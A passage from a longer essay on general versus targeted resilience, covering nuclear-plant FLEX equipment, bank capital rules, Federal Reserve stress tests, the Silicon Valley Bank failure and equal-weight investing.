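The main argument for general protection is that one purchase can protect against many threats, including some that nobody has listed. A society that buys a separate defence for each threat has to guess correctly which threats to include. The main argument against general protection is that specific protection is often far better against known threats. For example, a measles vaccine protects against measles more cheaply than spare hospital beds do.

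General protection is also hard to value. Suppose core damage at a nuclear plant would cost $100 billion. FLEX lowered its estimated probability at Duane Arnold by 0.72 percentage points, so in that one storm it was worth

$$0.0072 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$720\text{ million}$$

Six such storms would then repay the industry's $4 billion. If core damage cost only $10 billion, because the building around the reactor contained most of the radiation, it would take 56 storms. The conclusion depends on the cost of an accident, the frequency of severe storms and the reliability of pumps that nobody has run for days at a time, all of which are uncertain. The $4 billion also paid for other safety measures.

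Health ministries have an even harder time choosing what to buy. *Determinants and typologies of health system resilience* (2026) notes that the Global Health Security Index gives limited guidance on how its parts work together. A ministry trying to raise its score could spend money on laboratories, hospital staff or communication, with little evidence about which would save the most lives in the next pandemic.

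Carpenter and colleagues accept that general resilience may sometimes cost too much. They also warn that the features that provide it fade without maintenance, and that politicians with short horizons have little reason to maintain them. FLEX avoids part of this problem because the regulator requires it. Utility Dive reported that critics initially feared the industry had acted early to head off more expensive rules. If so, a general measure would have displaced better specific ones.

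Safeguards that people use regularly are easier to keep in working order. Staff at a laboratory that tests for flu each winter find out when its machines break, and a vaccination programme that reaches children every year already has the nurses, refrigerators and records it would need in a pandemic. A portable pump stored in a shed can break without anyone noticing, so someone has to keep paying for test runs long enough to show whether it works.

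## Bank capital, stress tests and simple rules

Capital, a bank's main reserve, is more general than a portable pump because it absorbs any loss of money in the same way. It is what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at their recorded values and repaid its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets that owes $95 billion to depositors and other lenders has $5 billion of capital. It can lose that much and still repay everyone, whether the loss comes from a recession, a fraud or a flood.

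Capital is the part of a bank's funding that the bank never has to repay, not cash in a vault. Shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors, so banks tend to prefer less capital than regulators want.

### Two rules for the same banks

Regulators can set the amount of capital by estimating how risky each asset is, or they can ignore risk and look only at size. If A_i is the value of each type of asset and w_i its estimated risk weight, the two kinds of rule are

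$$\text{capital} \ge 8\% \times \sum_i w_i A_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{capital} \ge 4.8\% \times \sum_i A_i$$

The second rule is a **leverage ratio**. Its usual international minimum is 3%, but this example uses 4.8% so that both rules require the same total capital from two hypothetical banks. Each bank has $100 billion of assets. Highly rated bonds have a risk weight of 20%, and business loans have a risk weight of 100%.

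| $ billion | Bond Bank | Loan Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and loans | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 |
| Assets after risk weighting | 36 | 84 |
| Capital under risk weights | 2.88 | 6.72 |
| Capital under the leverage ratio | 4.80 | 4.80 |

Risk weights favour Bond Bank, and the leverage ratio favours Loan Bank. This is how much capital they have left after three different shocks:

| $ billion | Bond Bank, risk weights | Bond Bank, leverage ratio | Loan Bank, risk weights | Loan Bank, leverage ratio |
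|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans lose 7% | 1.48 | 3.40 | 1.12 | −0.80 |
| Bonds lose 5% | −1.12 | 0.80 | 5.72 | 3.80 |
| Bonds lose 10% | −5.12 | −3.20 | 4.72 | 2.80 |

With risk weights, both banks survive the loan losses that the weights were designed for. But if the "safe" bonds fall by 5%, Bond Bank fails because it has more bonds and less capital. With the leverage ratio, Bond Bank survives a 5% fall but not a 10% fall, and Loan Bank has too little capital to survive a bad year for loans. Choosing between the two rules is similar to choosing between the optimised forest and the even forest.

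Regulators can also require whichever amount is higher. Both banks then survive the first two shocks, but they need 20% more capital in total. Basel III, the international agreement that followed the 2008 crisis, combines the two rules in this way. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare the approach to packing a coat, sunscreen and a helmet for a ski trip, since each protects against a different danger.

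### Which ratio predicted failures in 2008?

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) argued that bank regulators should use simpler rules. Its analogy was a dog, which can catch a frisbee without calculating its flight, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and Basel III was 616.

They compared about 100 large international banks as they stood just before the crisis. Banks that later failed or needed rescuing had significantly lower leverage ratios than those that survived, while the risk-weighted ratio did not reliably distinguish the two groups. But among smaller American banks, the risk-weighted ratio did better.

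Later work partly supports this. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, but both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Large banks may differ because they own more complicated assets, whose risks are harder to estimate.

*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) also argues for simple rules. In a later version, Aikman and coauthors report that simple indicators, such as leverage, often predicted the failure of large banks better than complex indicators did. In their simulations, simple methods were more likely to outperform complex ones when data were scarce and risks were fat-tailed.

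Buckmann and colleagues give a reason not to rely on the leverage ratio alone. They looked for rules that would have identified most of the large banks that later failed. Combining the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding produced fewer false alarms than using any one of them.

All these banks went through the same crisis, which began with mortgage securities that many people had considered safe. A crisis that began with risky business loans might have made risk weights look better. Few countries enforced a leverage ratio before 2008, so most banks had no reason to manipulate it, and a ratio may become a worse predictor once banks have to meet it. The United States did enforce one, but it counted only assets on the balance sheet, so banks could take risks elsewhere.

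### Does a flat rule reward risk?

Under a leverage ratio, Bond Bank could replace its bonds with risky loans and earn more interest without needing more capital. Critics therefore argue that a flat rule encourages banks to take more risk per dollar of assets.

Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2018), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found that a leverage ratio requirement leads banks to take more risk, but only slightly. At European banks that had to act to meet the requirement, risk-weighted assets rose by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points as a share of total assets. They concluded that the additional capital more than offset the added risk.

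The invented banks show why that is plausible. If Bond Bank's risk-weighted assets rose by 2.5 points, the risk-weighted rule would require another $0.2 billion of capital, but moving to the leverage ratio has already added $1.92 billion. If both rules apply, the risk-weighted rule also limits how much risk the bank can take.

A flat rule can also discourage banks from holding safe assets, such as US government bonds. The US Federal Reserve loosened its leverage rule for the largest banks in November 2025, partly for this reason. Michael Barr, a member of its board, voted against the change. According to his *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), the change cut the banks' own capital requirements by $219 billion, though their parent companies' requirements fell much less. Barr doubted that it would make the market for government bonds more resilient.

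### What a stress test prepares a bank for

In a **stress test**, a regulator describes an imaginary crisis and estimates how much capital each bank would lose in it. The Federal Reserve tests banks with at least $100 billion of assets. Its main scenario is a severe recession, with figures for variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), 21 models turn these figures into each bank's income and losses over nine quarters.

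Since 2020, the result has helped determine a "stress capital buffer", which banks need on top of a minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets:

$$\text{buffer} = \max\big(2.5\%,\;\; \text{starting ratio} - \text{lowest ratio} + \text{one year of dividends}\big)$$

If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 9% in the stress test and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. With the 4.5% minimum, it needs 8% in total, before any extra requirements for the largest banks.

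A stress test uses a specific scenario, but the capital banks raise because of it can also absorb other losses. In the first American test, in 2009, 10 of the 19 banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. Large banks' capital ratios have since risen from about 5% to at least 12%, which Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, attributes partly to the tests.

Covid-19 tested this reserve with a crisis that the scenarios had not described. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, while in the scenarios it had typically peaked at about 10%. The large banks kept lending and stayed above their minimum ratios. But large government payments to households and businesses prevented many expected defaults, so the banks' capital did not have to absorb the full shock.

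### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had about $210 billion of assets, many of them government-backed bonds that it had bought when interest rates were low. These bonds were almost certain to pay what they promised, but their market price fell when newer bonds began to pay more. For a change in interest rates of Δy,

$$\text{change in price} \approx -D \times \Delta y$$

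where D, the duration, is roughly the average time until the bond's payments arrive. With a duration of six years, a rise of 2.5 percentage points lowers the price by about 15%. At the end of 2022, the bank had lost about $15 billion in this way on bonds it intended to keep until they matured. Its capital was about $16 billion.

Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave those losses out of its capital. Its parent company therefore reported a risk-weighted ratio of about 12% and a leverage ratio of about 8%, and comfortably met both rules even though the reserve had almost gone.

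On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators then closed the bank. Most of the deposits were too large to be fully insured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly.

The Federal Reserve had never included the bank in its stress test. The bank's assets passed $100 billion in 2021, but because of a transition period its first test was not due until 2024. Banks of its size are generally tested only every other year.

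The test would probably have missed the problem anyway. In the severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and the rate on ten-year government bonds fell to 0.75%. A fall in rates raises the price of existing bonds, so the test would have shown the bank's bonds gaining value. Interest rates typically fell in the postwar American recessions on which the Federal Reserve based its scenarios.

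The Federal Reserve's 2023 scenarios, published a month before the failure, did include a separate shock with rising rates. It applied only to the trading positions of the eight largest banks and did not affect their capital requirements.

Rising interest rates were a known danger, having ruined many American savings institutions in the early 1980s. As with the Japanese sea walls, the list covered only some dangers of a known kind. The Federal Reserve also says that its stress tests do not primarily measure whether a bank could survive a rush of withdrawals, which it examines separately. More capital would have made customers less nervous, but a bank that has to sell its assets within a day also needs cash.

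### Do banks prepare for the test instead?

A bank can pass a stress test by raising capital, which helps in any crisis, or by finding something that improves only its test result. Barr describes "macro hedges" that some banks bought in the late 2010s. These were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they would have become too expensive to renew once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

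Suppose a hedge would pay a bank $4 billion in the recession simulated by a stress test, so the bank is allowed to hold $4 billion less capital. The bank has then exchanged capital that could absorb losses from any source for protection against one scenario. If the real shock is a rise in interest rates, the hedge pays nothing and the bank has $4 billion less capital to absorb its losses.

There is also statistical evidence that banks respond to the test. Marcia Cornett and colleagues (2020) found in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter the test measured, then reversed the increase. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat (2019) found in *Stress Testing Effects on Portfolio Similarities Among Large US Banks* that banks with poor results made their portfolios more like those of banks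 with good results.

The second finding is more worrying for unforeseen shocks. A safer portfolio is good for each bank, but if all of them choose the same one, anything the test missed can hurt them all at once. The Federal Reserve calls a related danger "model monoculture", in which banks rely on its models instead of their own.

### Should banks see the test in advance?

Groups representing large banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, arguing that it should not set capital requirements with models and scenarios that the public had no chance to comment on. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models in full and invite comments every year on the scenarios and any major changes to the models.

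The Federal Reserve tested banks again in 2026 but kept their existing capital buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, the official in charge of bank supervision, said this would leave time to correct the models after public feedback (Bloomberg, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, objected that the buffers were out of date.

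Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell less in the June test than in any year since 2020. The banks may have become stronger, but Barr had also described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards, and the final version was very similar.

The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the reforms on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, with Barr against, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. From 2028, buffers will depend on the average of a bank's last two stress test results, as 鲍 explains in a Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. If a bank's projected loss of capital rises from 3% to 5%, for example, the calculation will use 4%. The Federal Reserve expects the changes together to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially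 changing their overall level.

One argument for openness is fairness, since a bank whose requirement rises by billions of dollars can check the calculation and see whether regulators treated it like its competitors. Openness also lets outside experts find mistakes in the models and helps investors interpret the results, and banks that can predict their requirements may be more willing to lend. It is uncertain how much useful advice regulators will receive. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments, though the models were open to comment separately.

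Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warns that banks could move into assets whose risk the models underestimate. They would complain only about models that are too strict, so requirements would gradually fall. They might also keep less capital above the required amount, because they would no longer need a margin for surprising test results.

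Barr also warns that slow consultations could leave the test out of date, as happened with the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies that the government took over in 2008. Their regulator had published the test as a formal rule. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Scott Frame and colleagues (2015) found that the regulator had not updated the model's estimates as the mortgage market changed, and that its house-price scenario was too mild.

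The Federal Reserve acknowledges most of these dangers but judges that the benefits justify them. It also moved the date on which it measures banks' balance sheets from 31 December to 30 September, which falls before it publishes the proposed scenarios. This stops banks from rearranging their assets after seeing the scenarios, although the test now uses older data. Banks can still adapt to the models, which will change little from year to year, and to published guides that make future scenarios easier to predict.

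It is too early to measure the effect on capital. Barr calculated that three of the new models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Federal Reserve expected a new model of banks' revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on the banks' own estimates, and banks have an incentive to make those optimistic.

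The dispute is hard to settle because the same test is used both to set a legal requirement and to find unexpected weaknesses. Banks can reasonably ask to know how regulators calculate the requirement, but a test for unexpected weaknesses works better if they can't prepare for it, as in SAIL-ON. Barr would have fixed rules set the buffers, so that supervisors could use many changing scenarios to look for weaknesses. A bank's requirement would then fit its particular risks less closely, a drawback Barr accepts.

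This seems the better arrangement for unforeseen shocks, provided the fixed buffers are large enough. The fixed rule would keep a general reserve in place, and banks would gain less by preparing for one particular scenario. But supervisors would need the power and the will to act on what they found, because a poor stress test result would no longer raise a bank's requirement automatically.

### Dividing money equally

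Investors face a similar choice between estimates and a simple rule. In the standard theory, they calculate the best mix of assets from estimates of each asset's expected return, its volatility and how it moves with the others. The simple alternative, called the 1/N rule, is to put the same amount into each of N assets.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 other strategies on seven datasets. They calculated each strategy's weights from past returns, then measured its return over the following month. None of the 14 consistently beat 1/N on risk-adjusted performance.

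Average returns are very hard to estimate. If an asset's yearly return has a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in its average after T years is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

For a σ of 20%, ten years of data leave an error of about 6 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences an investor wants to detect. Reducing the error to 1 point would take 400 years of data. An optimiser makes this worse by putting the most money into assets whose estimated returns happen to be too high. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N.

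Defenders of optimisation reply that this was an unfairly weak version of it. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argued that short samples had produced absurd forecasts, and that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when given longer histories or sensible assumptions about returns. *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011) showed that mixing an optimised portfolio with an equally weighted one often beat both. This resembles the partial protection in the forest example, where a small step towards the even design helped a lot.

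The 3,000 months come from a calculation in which the world never changes, although these results are often cited as evidence that simple rules work in an unpredictable world. The optimiser does worse in that calculation because of estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Unforeseen change is a different problem, and more data from before the change may not help. A bank could have measured mortgage defaults in the 1990s perfectly and still have been unprepared for a nationwide fall in US house prices.

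Equal division can also help when conditions change. Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal proved in *The 1/N Investment Strategy Is Optimal Under High Model Ambiguity* (2012) that, under certain conditions, a DRO investor's best portfolio approaches equal division as the radius grows. Like the even forest, an equally divided portfolio avoids relying heavily on any one asset.

But dividing money equally protects only against changes in how the listed assets perform relative to one another. It does little when nearly all of them fall together, as most shares did in 2008. The result also depends on how the investor draws up the list. Someone who divides money equally among a share fund, a government bond fund and eight mortgage funds has put 80% of it into mortgages.
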